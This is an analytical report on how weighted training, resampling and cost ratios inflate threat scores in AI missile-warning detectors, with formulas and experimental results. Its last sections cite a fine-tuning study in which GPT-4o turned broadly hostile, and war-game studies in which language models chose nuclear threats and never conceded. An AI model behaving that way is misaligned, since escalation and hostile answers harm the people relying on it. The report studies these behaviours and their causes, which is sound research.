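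However, several Chinese teams want software to merge data from different sensors into a single verdict, which could weaken an important check. Merging the data can cut noise and save time, but operators may then be unable to tell whether a satellite and a radar each detected the missile independently. American procedure relies on that agreement between sensors. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks such a rule, though they admit this is hard to know, and a secret launch procedure would be unlikely to appear in an engineering journal.

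The intended response matters in China too. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military writers discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a way to intercept them, not as a trigger for nuclear retaliation. A low alarm threshold makes much more sense for interception than for retaliation.

China's official position gives it a further reason to avoid false alarms. Its November 2025 white paper calls for early warning and "rapid response", according to Saalman, but also repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A launch on a false warning would break that promise, which some American officials believe China has already abandoned. In the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), analysts trace such worst-case assumptions to China's secrecy and caution that they describe a possible outcome but not necessarily the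 most likely one.

### How blame changes the ratio in practice

Officials rarely state a cost ratio, but how they treat the people who make each error shows how serious they think it is. After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the two senior American commanders in Hawaii lost their posts within two weeks, and a presidential commission accused them of dereliction of duty. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended removing the army's chief of staff and the head of military intelligence.

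False warnings seldom end careers. A crew loses sleep, an air force burns fuel, and a rival becomes a little more nervous, so the harm is spread across many people and hard to trace. An officer who wants to avoid blame may therefore act on a higher R than the country's interests justify. A false warning can still end careers when the public notices it. After Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false missile alert in January 2018, the agency fired the employee responsible and its head resigned.

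The 2011 Strategic Command instruction similarly treats the two errors unequally in its rules for theatre crews. Hayes reports that an operator who fails to release a report of a real missile has caused a "mission failure". If the operator reports a missile that doesn't exist, the crew must cancel the report and correct it on a conference call. In peacetime, operators must take two actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. Such rules are defensible when people respond to the reports by taking shelter. But if developers trained software to imitate these operators' decisions, it could learn the same preference for false alarms over missed attacks and apply it in systems where the response is more dangerous.

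Punishing people for missed attacks also doesn't fix the reasons they miss them. At Pearl Harbor, a radar crew detected the Japanese aircraft nearly an hour before the attack, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due that morning. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) gives a similar example from Vietnam, where American analysts detected a Communist build-up in 1968 but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. In both cases, people gave too little weight to the possibility of an attack. Fear of blame might make their successors raise more alarms without making them better at interpreting the evidence.

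False alarms can cause missed attacks. In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and many historians think this made its leaders slower to mobilise before Egypt attacked in October. Falcone, a US Navy lieutenant, writes that people who monitor warning systems examine tracks less carefully after repeated false positives and become more likely to miss a real threat. Falcone's evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible.

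If false alarms do make crews miss later attacks, there is a ceiling on the effective value of R, the cost of a missed attack relative to the direct cost of a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm adds a small amount, e, to the expected number of real attacks that crews later miss. A false alarm then costs 1 + eR units instead of 1, so the effective ratio is R/(1 + eR), which stays below 1/e. If one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a missed attack, an R of 1,000 falls to 500, and an R of a million falls to about 999. That value of e is surely too high for nuclear attacks, which are rare, but it might be realistic for an air-defence battery under daily fire. Even a commander there who cared only about missed attacks would have to limit false alarms.

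## How weighting missed attacks in training inflates threat scores

Once planners have settled on a cost ratio, engineers can build it into a warning system by adjusting the alarm threshold or by weighting the training penalty. In the ideal case, both methods raise the same alarms, but weighting the penalty also inflates the threat score. With a weight of 99 on real attacks, an event that has a 1 per cent chance of being an attack gets a score of 0.5.

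### The score that minimises a weighted loss

Take a group of events that look identical to the model, and let p be the share of them that are real attacks. The model has to give them all the same score, s. If developers use the logarithmic loss function and multiply the penalty on real attacks by R, the average penalty for the group is:

−Rp ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The first part comes from the real attacks and shrinks as the score rises. The second part comes from the harmless events and grows. Training moves the score towards the point where the sum is smallest, which is where the derivative with respect to s is zero:

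Rp/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s)

Solving for s gives:

s = Rp/(Rp + 1 − p)

If R is 1, a model minimises the loss by giving the true probabilities, so the score equals p. Statisticians call such a loss function proper. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that weighting has the same effect on any smooth proper loss function, including squared error, so switching to another such function doesn't avoid the inflation.

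The odds implied by the score, s/(1 − s), are always R times the true odds, p/(1 − p). The table shows the resulting scores for three weights.

| True probability of attack | Score with R = 9 | Score with R = 99 | Score with R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

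A heavy weight also compresses the scores of the most worrying events near the top of the scale. With R = 99, an event with an even chance of being an attack scores 0.99, and one with a 90 per cent chance scores 0.999. A commander might respond very differently to those two events but could hardly tell them apart on a display.

Anyone who knows R can run the formula backwards to recover the true probability:

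p = s/(s + R(1 − s))

With R = 99, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 8 per cent. The Defense Innovation Unit's request does not specify what its confidence scores mean. If a vendor had trained the model with R = 99, a score of 0.8 would mean a probability of about 4 per cent, and with R = 1,000 it would mean about 0.4 per cent.

### When the inflation does harm

Inflated scores do not by themselves cause extra false alarms. A weighted score reaches 0.5 exactly when Rp is at least 1 − p, or equivalently when p is at least 1/(1 + R), which is the lowest-cost threshold from detection theory. A weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1/(1 + R). The two models also rank events in the same order, so they have the same sensitivity.

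If R reflects the true costs and the threshold stays at 0.5, the weighted system raises only the alarms that those costs justify. This weakens the argument that weighted training must produce more false alarms.

The trouble starts when a person or another program treats the score as a probability. With R = 99, 11 out of 12 events that score 0.9 are harmless. If a second program takes its input from this model and recommends dispersing bombers whenever the probability of attack passes 50 per cent, it will recommend dispersal once the true probability passes 1 per cent, a threshold that nobody may have intended.

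The inverse formula also shows how far the threshold falls when developers and operators both account for the same cost ratio. Suppose developers train a model with R = 99, and an operator then sets the threshold at 0.01 instead of 0.5. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a true probability of about 1 in 9,800, so the system raises alarms at odds about 99 times longer than the costs justify. In general, counting the same ratio twice lowers the true probability that triggers an alarm from 1/(1 + R) to 1/(1 + R²).

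Engineers could easily account for unequal error costs twice. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 guide to AI in radiology, describes handling these costs with either a weighted loss during development or a more sensitive setting at deployment. If one company trains the model and a military unit sets the threshold years later, each may think it is responsible for adjusting for the costs.

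A second weight, added because real events are rare, can have the same effect. To balance the two classes in the Space Force's data, a developer would use a weight of about 1,200. This weight gives a score of 0.5 to a track that looks no more like a missile than the average track. If the developer then multiplies the weight by a cost ratio of 99, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1 in 119,000. The system would raise alarms for tracks that look much less like missiles than the average track.

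Combining sensors can have a similar result. Suppose one model scores satellite data and another scores radar data, both with R = 99, and a third program combines the scores as if they were true probabilities from independent sensors. The program multiplies the evidence from the two sensors, so it also multiplies the inflation, and the combined odds of an attack come out 9,801 (99 × 99) times too high. Both models could be working as designed, and adding the second sensor, which should protect against false alarms, would still increase the exaggeration.

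### Weighted training on chest X-rays

A real model might not reach the score that minimises its loss, so the formula needs an experimental check. Caplin and colleagues tested it on 112,120 public chest X-rays. They retrained a neural network for detecting pneumonia, putting 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 of the total weight on the pneumonia cases, which corresponds to R = 1, 9 or 99. The network's original developers had used a weight close to the heaviest of these because pneumonia was rare in the data.

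For each weight, the researchers trained 400 networks. They scored each X-ray by averaging the outputs of 80 networks that had not trained on it, sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score, and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. Without extra weight, the scores matched the rates. With R = 9 and R = 99, the scores were far too high, by close to the amount the formula predicts. Applying the inverse formula made the scores match the rates again.

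A later paper, *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025), reports that only 1.3 per cent of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label and calls the scores from the heaviest weight "extremely misleading about the likelihood of pneumonia". With that weight, the formula would give a patient of average risk a score of about 0.56. A doctor who didn't know about the weight might think this patient probably had pneumonia.

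The researchers think the inverse formula probably worked so well because they averaged the scores of many networks. A single deep network is often overconfident, meaning its scores are too close to 0 or 1, and averaging reduces this. In a warning system that relied on one network, weighting could push all the scores up while overconfidence pushed them towards 0 or 1, but the inverse formula would correct only the effect of weighting.

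### Whether weighting also weakens learning

The effects described so far change the scale of the scores but not how well the model tells attacks from harmless events. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that weighting can also make the model worse at telling them apart.

The researchers trained some models with a weight of 99 on one class and others with no extra weight. They then used the formula to convert the unweighted models' scores to what training with the weight should have produced, and compared both sets of scores on the weighted loss. The models trained with the weight did worse, even though they had been trained to minimise that loss. If weighting only changed the scale of the scores, the two methods should have tied.

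The researchers repeated this for four conditions visible on chest X-rays and for two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR collections, which are standard image-recognition tests. The table gives the advantage of unweighted training, averaged over five runs. The last column covers decisions, where a correct answer on the emphasised class counts 99 times as much as one on any other class.

| Class with a weight of 99 | Reduction in weighted loss | Improvement in decisions |
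|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

For every class except infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. But the effect on decisions was usually small, because most score differences did not move a case across the threshold. The loss for cats was also already very low, so the 27 per cent reduction only took it from 0.033 to 0.024.

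Autor and colleagues explain the result by how much a model's loss falls when it gets better at telling cases apart. Suppose a model gives the same score to two equally large groups of events, one with a 20 per cent chance of being attacks and one with a 60 per cent chance. Separating the groups would lower the average unweighted loss by 0.086. With R = 99, the model would score both groups at 0.985 before separating them, and at 0.961 and 0.993 afterwards. If the two weights are scaled to average 1, so that weighting doesn't simply make every penalty bigger, the loss would fall by only 0.0045. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, so a distinction that hardly lowers it has little influence on what the model learns.

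If all the weight were on attacks, the model could minimise its loss by giving every event a score of 1, regardless of the sensor data.

However, most events that a warning system screens are very unlikely to be attacks, and weighting matters less for them. Separating events with a 0.1 per cent chance of being attacks from those with a 1.9 per cent chance lowers the loss by about 0.005 without weights and about 0.006 with them. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might be better in some settings, where the early stages of learning are very easy. But weighting clearly did harm in their own training, even though pneumonia made up only 0.3 per cent of the data.

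The harm may also be smaller for a system that only has to choose between "attack" and "no attack". The X-ray models in *Misaligned by Design* had to choose among several conditions. In their 2025 experiment, Caplin and colleagues used a yes-or-no pneumonia detector, corrected all its scores with the formula, and compared training weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Training with the lightest weight gave the lowest loss even when they measured loss with the heaviest, but the difference was only about 0.4 per cent, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. They also averaged many networks, so it is unclear whether the simpler task or the averaging explains why the difference was so small.

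If averaging made the difference, part of the damage could be ordinary noise. A heavy weight makes training depend on a few examples from the rare class, so their quirks influence the model more. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are simply more efficient. They reject it because unweighted models with uncorrected scores did worse than weighted ones. That doesn't seem decisive, since uncorrected scores would do badly on a weighted loss just for being on the wrong scale. The distinction matters to developers of warning systems, who have few real examples to train on. More real examples would reduce noise, but they would not change how little the weighted loss falls when a model separates likely attacks from very likely ones.

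### Changing the data instead of the loss

Developers can produce much the same inflation without changing the loss function. If they copy every real missile in the training data 1,200 times (oversampling), the model trains as though missiles were as common as false tracks. They can also discard false tracks until the two classes are equal (undersampling), or create artificial missiles by blending the features of real ones, as the popular method SMOTE does. Caplin and colleagues show that for any weight, some amount of resampling should distort the scores in the same way. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its loss function was unweighted even though its scores were just as inflated.

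Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by one of the three methods, then tested every version on patients with the original mix of outcomes. Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk, and any change was usually slightly for the worse. But it made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. A model that always predicted 50 per cent would score 0.25.

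One of their cases fits the formula almost exactly. About 11 per cent of 4,407 patients with chest pain had coronary artery disease, or one for every eight patients without it. Balancing the two groups should therefore multiply the model's odds of disease by eight. The researchers balanced them by oversampling, and the calibration figures imply that the resulting odds were about eight times too high. The model's ability to rank the patients did not change.

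In one clear exception to the pattern on ranking, undersampling improved a model's ability to pick out dangerously low readings in a set of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care. The area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score, which measures the error in predicted risks, rose from 0.016 to 0.118, so those risks became far less reliable.

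These results agree with most other recent work on resampling. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed independent studies and found that the strongest evidence concerned calibration. Balanced training repeatedly made models overestimate the chance of the rare outcome. In their own benchmark, choosing a better threshold for an unweighted model balanced the two kinds of error better than SMOTE did. None of the 71 studies they examined on methods for imbalanced data had reported calibration, so researchers could have recommended these methods for years without noticing their effect on the predicted probabilities.

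*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* provides the best evidence against a general rule. Liu (2026) tested models built from many decision trees on five public datasets. Class weights raised the average calibration gap, the difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, only from 0.052 to 0.058, compared with 0.186 for undersampling. Four of the datasets had only about two or three common cases for each rare one, so the weights were small. But in the fifth the ratio was 70 to 1, and the gap still rose only from 0.008 to 0.009, although the formula predicts odds 70 times too high.

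A likely reason is that these models can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which leaves the penalties so close to zero that multiplying them by 70 changes very little. The effect of weights can fade in deep networks for a related reason. The X-ray experiments show that weights alone can inflate scores severely, although Liu concludes that the damage comes from altering the data rather than from weighting the loss. Whether weights inflate scores seems to depend on the kind of model and how closely it fits its training data, so nobody can work out how inflated a system's scores are from its weight alone.

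In the same study, undersampling raised the gap to 0.395 on the most imbalanced dataset, mainly because it left only about 50 examples to train on. A developer who had a few dozen real attacks in an archive and discarded harmless events to match them would face the same problem.

### Where unequal penalties help

Autor and colleagues found that weighted training did much better on the weighted objective than unweighted training when nobody adjusted the unweighted model's scores. This supports using a weighted model where engineers cannot change the 50 per cent alarm threshold.

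Engineers who inspect computer chips face a problem similar to that of warning crews, because missing a defective pattern usually costs more than flagging a normal one. In *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Barnes and Henn (2023) tested asymmetric focal losses as a way to reduce the total cost of both errors. These losses shrink the penalty on examples the model already gets right and treat the two classes differently. For cost ratios above 64 and thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, they cut the total cost by 15 to 40 per cent compared with ordinary weighted cross-entropy. The tests used public image collections rather than factory images.

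This is good evidence that the form of an unequal penalty matters, but it does not show that building costs into training is better than choosing the right threshold. With a cost ratio above 64, the lowest-cost threshold for a calibrated model is below 1.6 per cent, far from the range where Barnes and Henn found this advantage. Their saving of 15 to 40 per cent is also relative to another weighted loss, not to an unweighted model with a threshold chosen to fit the costs.

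Resampling can also help simple models. Intharah and colleagues describe another researcher's benchmark of 104 datasets and four fairly basic kinds of model, in which SMOTE did better on average than leaving the data alone. For decision trees, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.812 to 0.881. Later studies with stronger models mostly found no such gain. A developer whose model has to be very simple, perhaps because hardware is limited, would have more reason to try resampling than one with a powerful network.

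### What carries over to military warning

None of these experiments used military data, but the formula still applies because it depends only on the loss function and on how close the model gets to minimising it. If developers trained a missile detector with a weight of 99 and it fitted new data as well as the X-ray networks did, its scores would be inflated by about as much. It is harder to predict how much learning the detector would lose, because that loss ranged from almost nothing to 27 per cent across tasks that were much more similar to each other than to missile warning.

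Synthetic data could make the inflation harder to undo. When Liu applied a version of the inverse formula to models trained with SMOTE, their calibration did not improve. This is probably because blending real examples changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, and the formula can correct only for how common it is. Refitting the scores to real data that the models had not trained on cut the average gap from 0.090 to 0.026. Simulated attacks could also differ from real ones in ways that no formula can correct, although they are not the same as SMOTE's blended examples.

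That kind of refitting needs real cases. Doctors can compare a model's scores with what happened to more than a thousand pneumonia patients. A warning crew could do the same for ordinary missile launches, but not for nuclear attacks on the United States, because there have been none. If the vendor doesn't disclose how heavily it weighted missed attacks and the mix of its training data, the crew may be unable to find out what a score of 0.9 means.

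## Whether the bias lasts and whether it spreads to other judgements

The formula for weighted scores multiplies the odds of every event by R, assuming that the model minimises its average loss over all the events it could meet. Under that assumption, the formula seems to support critics of unequal error costs, who argue that weighted training makes a model overstate threats systematically. Large neural networks often train differently, going over a fixed set of examples until they make almost no errors on it, and the weight can then stop having an effect.

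### Networks that outgrow the weight

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. They used 5,000 pictures of each animal and 17 weights, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the two had no clear relationship.

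The networks also came to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label. Networks with the same weight but different random starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the weighted models' agreement, because each of their labels was a majority vote among nine networks, which removes noise. Still, a weight of 256 on dogs clearly had not produced a network that labelled almost every picture a dog.

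This is the best technical objection to the claim that weighted training produces threat-biased systems. If a missile detector behaved like these networks, even a very heavy penalty on missed detections would have little lasting effect on which tracks it labelled as missiles.

Byrd and Lipton also found the effect in BERT, an early Google language model they trained to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128:1. After about 230 passes, the networks labelled half of the test pictures as dogs, the correct share, whatever weighting was used. Vo's study is small, with three runs per setting, but its results agree with the original.

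### Why the effect fades

For an example that a network labels correctly, the margin measures how far its output is from the point where the label would change. Under the logarithmic loss, the penalty on an example with a large margin m is about e^(−m). A weight of R changes this to:

R × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln R))

A weight of R therefore has the same effect as shortening the margin by ln R, which is about 5.5 when R is 256. That is a big change early in training, when margins might be 1 or 2. But a network that can separate the two classes perfectly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs, so the margins keep growing and a difference of 5.5 eventually hardly matters.

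Suppose the most missile-like false track in an archive sits at 0 on an evidence scale and the faintest real missile sits at 1. The model puts its boundary at c, and k measures how steeply its output rises as the evidence gets stronger. If only these two tracks matter, the weighted loss is lowest when c is about:

1/2 − ln(R)/(2k)

With R = 256, the boundary is at about 0.22 when k is 10, 0.47 when k is 100 and 0.497 when k is 1,000. As k increases, the boundary moves back towards the midpoint, where an unweighted model would put it.

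Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the same result without algebra in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 256 is like putting 256 copies of it in the data. The copies are all in the same place, so they do not move the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

The fading can be very slow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for simple linear models the weights change the speed of training but not the final boundary. Their upper bound on the remaining distance from that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, too, the weighted networks started to converge only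 long after they had labelled every training example correctly.

Even when the weight's effect has faded, the scores may not be good probabilities. In the example with k at 1,000, a track at 0.51, just past the middle of the gap, would score about 0.999998. Byrd and Lipton measured which labels the networks chose, not whether their probabilities were accurate. A warning crew's detector could therefore have no lasting bias towards missiles and still score doubtful tracks as near certainties.

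### When the weight lasts

The weight's effect fades only if the network can separate its training examples and trains for long enough to do so. If some missiles and some false tracks look identical to the model, it has to get one or the other wrong, and the weight determines which. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear models on overlapping data, the weights affect the final answer however long training lasts. Vo trained two models on points arranged in interlocking crescents. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, still favoured the weighted class after 10,000 passes. The effect disappeared in a small neural network, which could curve its boundary between the crescents.

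Noisy labels do not guarantee this kind of overlap. Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of their training pictures the wrong label, so that no sensible rule could fit them all. Weighting some errors more heavily still had little effect, because the network memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones. Noise preserves the effect of the weighting only if something stops the network from memorising the wrong labels.

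L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values and so stops the margins from growing without limit, restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's networks. Vo found the same, but only when the training data had equal numbers of cats and dogs. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, probably because it doesn't limit the size of the parameters.

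Engineers usually choose the strength of L2 regularisation to help a model perform well on new data, not to reflect how bad a missed attack would be. Two vendors could therefore use the same cost ratio and deliver detectors that inflate the threat by very different amounts.

Stopping training early is probably the most common reason a weight's effect lasts. Engineers typically train BERT on a new task for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before their most heavily weighted versions stabilized. A model that stops after four passes has had little time for the effect to fade.

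Developers also have a reason to want the early effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. A developer who had only a few examples of real missiles might therefore weight them heavily and stop early just to get a competent detector, which would also produce the inflated scores.

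The effect of weighting can also last when developers adapt a large existing network by retraining only its last layer, because that layer often has too few adjustable parameters to separate all the new examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) found in *Thumb on the Scale* that weighting still works in this setting, but that balancing the two error rates takes a heavier weight than the class ratio suggests. If the rare class makes up 20 per cent of the data and there are five examples for every parameter, their formula gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. With one real missile for every 1,200 false tracks, no finite weight would balance the errors unless there were at least 600 examples per parameter. A developer who kept raising the weight to balance the errors could end up with a very large one.

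Wang and colleagues designed a loss function whose penalties shrink more slowly as margins grow, so that the weights keep their influence even in a network that fits its training data perfectly. It beat ordinary weighted training by up to 9 per cent in test accuracy. In the case they analysed, the best weight was roughly the cube of the class ratio, or about 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one.

This probably explains why the effect of the weights lasted in Caplin and colleagues' X-ray networks but not in the cat and dog networks. An X-ray often does not show clearly whether a patient has pneumonia, so the classes overlap. The X-ray networks also closely matched the formula on new X-rays, which suggests that they had not memorised their training labels.

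### Training on simulated attacks

SIPRI (2024) described missile early-warning systems as relying on rule-based AI, in which developers write the rules themselves. A weighted loss can't bias such systems because they have no learned scores to inflate. Whether the bias lasts or spreads matters for newer software that learns from data, such as SciTec's.

Software that only has to recognise missile launches can learn from real ones. At five launches a month, ten years of data would contain about 600 real missiles and 720,000 false tracks. A large network could memorise 600 missiles, so whether the weight still affected its judgements after training would depend on how long the developers trained the network and how strongly they regularised it.

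Software built to recognise a nuclear attack on the United States has no real examples to learn from. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, expect developers to fill the gap with simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the training data will be wrong too, and there may be few real events to reveal the mistake. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one.

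Researchers already use simulated missile data in related work. *Dynamic classification of ballistic missiles using neural networks and hidden Markov models* (2014) reports that two kinds of model identified missile types correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on simulated flights. In *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues used 8,000 simulated trajectories to train a network to infer a missile's properties from its path. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes tools for analysing infrared satellite data, including a classifier and a filter for false data. Its developers trained the tools on synthetic data and evaluated them with six Space Force satellite operators. This work shows that simulation is practical, but good results on simulated flights are weak evidence of how a detector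 would handle a real attack.

Training a detector on simulated attacks and real harmless events could make it less likely to report a threat. A simulator may leave traces in its output, such as noise that is too regular, and the detector could use them to separate the two classes perfectly. The effect of any weight on missed attacks would then fade with enough training. The detector would have learned to recognise simulations, and it might miss a real attack that lacked those traces. A heavier penalty on missed attacks would not help, because the detector would already be catching every simulated attack.

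Engineers who build drone detectors have a milder version of this problem. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that detectors trained only on synthetic images often perform poorly on real ones. The researchers trained detectors mainly on synthetic images, then fine-tuned them on a small number of real ones. They also added pictures of birds as harmless lookalikes, which helped some detectors but could introduce a mismatch of its own. Developers of missile-warning software could similarly add real data from sun glare and test launches, but they could not add data from a real attack.

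More realistic simulations could make the weight's effect last longer. Developers could make some simulated attacks as faint as real ones might be, so that they overlap with harmless events, and generate new attacks for every training pass, so that the network could not memorise them. These changes would keep the detector in the conditions where a weight of 100 multiplies the odds by about 100.

Training a detector on far too many simulated attacks could bias it for longer than weighting the loss would. Byrd and Lipton found that removing many of the pictures of one of two animals shifted the network's labels towards the other, and that weighting the loss did not undo the shift. Unlike extra copies, new examples can differ from those already in the training set and move the boundary between the two labels, and a simulator can produce as many varied attacks as a developer wants.

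A detector could also both raise false alarms and miss real missiles, even if its training penalised the two errors equally. The European Leadership Network warns that an AI system might mistake an unfamiliar atmospheric phenomenon for a missile, or a missile for a meteor.

Developers can check whether a weight has lasted without data from real attacks. They could train the same model with R at 1, 10 and 100 and compare the scores on ordinary events that none of the versions had seen. If the weight has lasted in full, the odds from the version with R at 100 will be about 100 times those from the version with R at 1. If it has faded completely, the odds will be about the same. This check measures only the effect of the weight, so it would not reveal a bias that all three versions had picked up from the simulator.

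### What would count as general suspicion

Training a language model to avoid missing attacks might also make it more suspicious of ambiguous emails, trade disputes or diplomatic messages. A program that only scores infrared tracks doesn't carry this risk because it makes no wider judgements. The tool that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would make them, since it would have to interpret intelligence reports as well as sensor data.

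A threat-seeing disposition can be defined as a tendency, caused by training on warning tasks, to give hostile explanations in other tasks a higher probability than the evidence supports. This definition excludes a model that correctly puts the chance of an attack at 2 per cent but still recommends caution, and a model that inflates its scores only on warning reports. It also excludes a model that overestimates the chance of rain as much as the chance of an attack, because that model misjudges rare events in general.

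Researchers could test for such a disposition by fine-tuning several copies of one language model on the same reports. One copy would have equal penalties, a second would have a weight of 100 on missed attacks, and a third would have the same weight on missing something rare but not hostile, such as a volcanic eruption. The researchers would then ask each copy for probabilities on unrelated questions with known answers, such as whether an email was fraudulent or whether a company went on to sue a rival. The cases would have to be obscure or recent enough that their outcomes were not in the model's training data.

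If the hostile explanation was true in 20 per cent of cases, a well-calibrated copy would give it an average probability of about 20 per cent. Doubling the odds would raise that to 33 per cent. Such a rise would be strong evidence of a threat-seeing disposition if it appeared only in the copy with the weight on missed attacks and increased with a larger weight.

There is a technical reason to expect little or no spread. In the ideal case, a weight of 100 adds about 4.6 to the natural logarithm of the odds for every event. A network can make that change with a single adjustment to its final output, without processing the reports differently or representing other countries as more hostile.

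The risk may be greater if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and developers reward or penalise it for the final verdict. Training would then also reinforce whatever reasoning led to a report of an attack. The model could develop a habit of dismissing innocent explanations and might carry it into other work, though this is a guess about how such training would generalise.

Research on fine-tuning gives some support to the worry that the bias could spread to other judgements, because it shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour well outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

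But Betley and colleagues changed the content of the examples, not the penalty on one kind of error. The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. This suggests that the apparent malice of the answers mattered, and a report that is too quick to warn of an attack isn't malicious. The effect also varied between models. Their experiment makes it reasonable to test for a threat-seeing disposition, but it is little help in predicting the result.

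### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Studies of language models in simulated nuclear crises offer uncertain evidence that models already have this disposition. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. On some turns, a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one.

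Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Payne also compared the forecasts with what the opponents did:

| Model | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Average error in forecasting the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 points too aggressive |
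| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 55 points too aggressive |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 43 points too restrained |

A model can make aggressive decisions without overestimating the threat. Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased on average, but it used tactical nuclear weapons more often than Gemini, whose forecasts were the most exaggerated. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, yet it used these weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of the games without one. With three models and so few games, this is weak evidence about what causes escalation.

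*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on much simpler questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text described a threat to the country's survival. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from a fixed list of actions.

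In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Every model chose nuclear use itself less than 2 per cent of the time. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country being advised made a bigger difference. The average share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. That gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than a bias.

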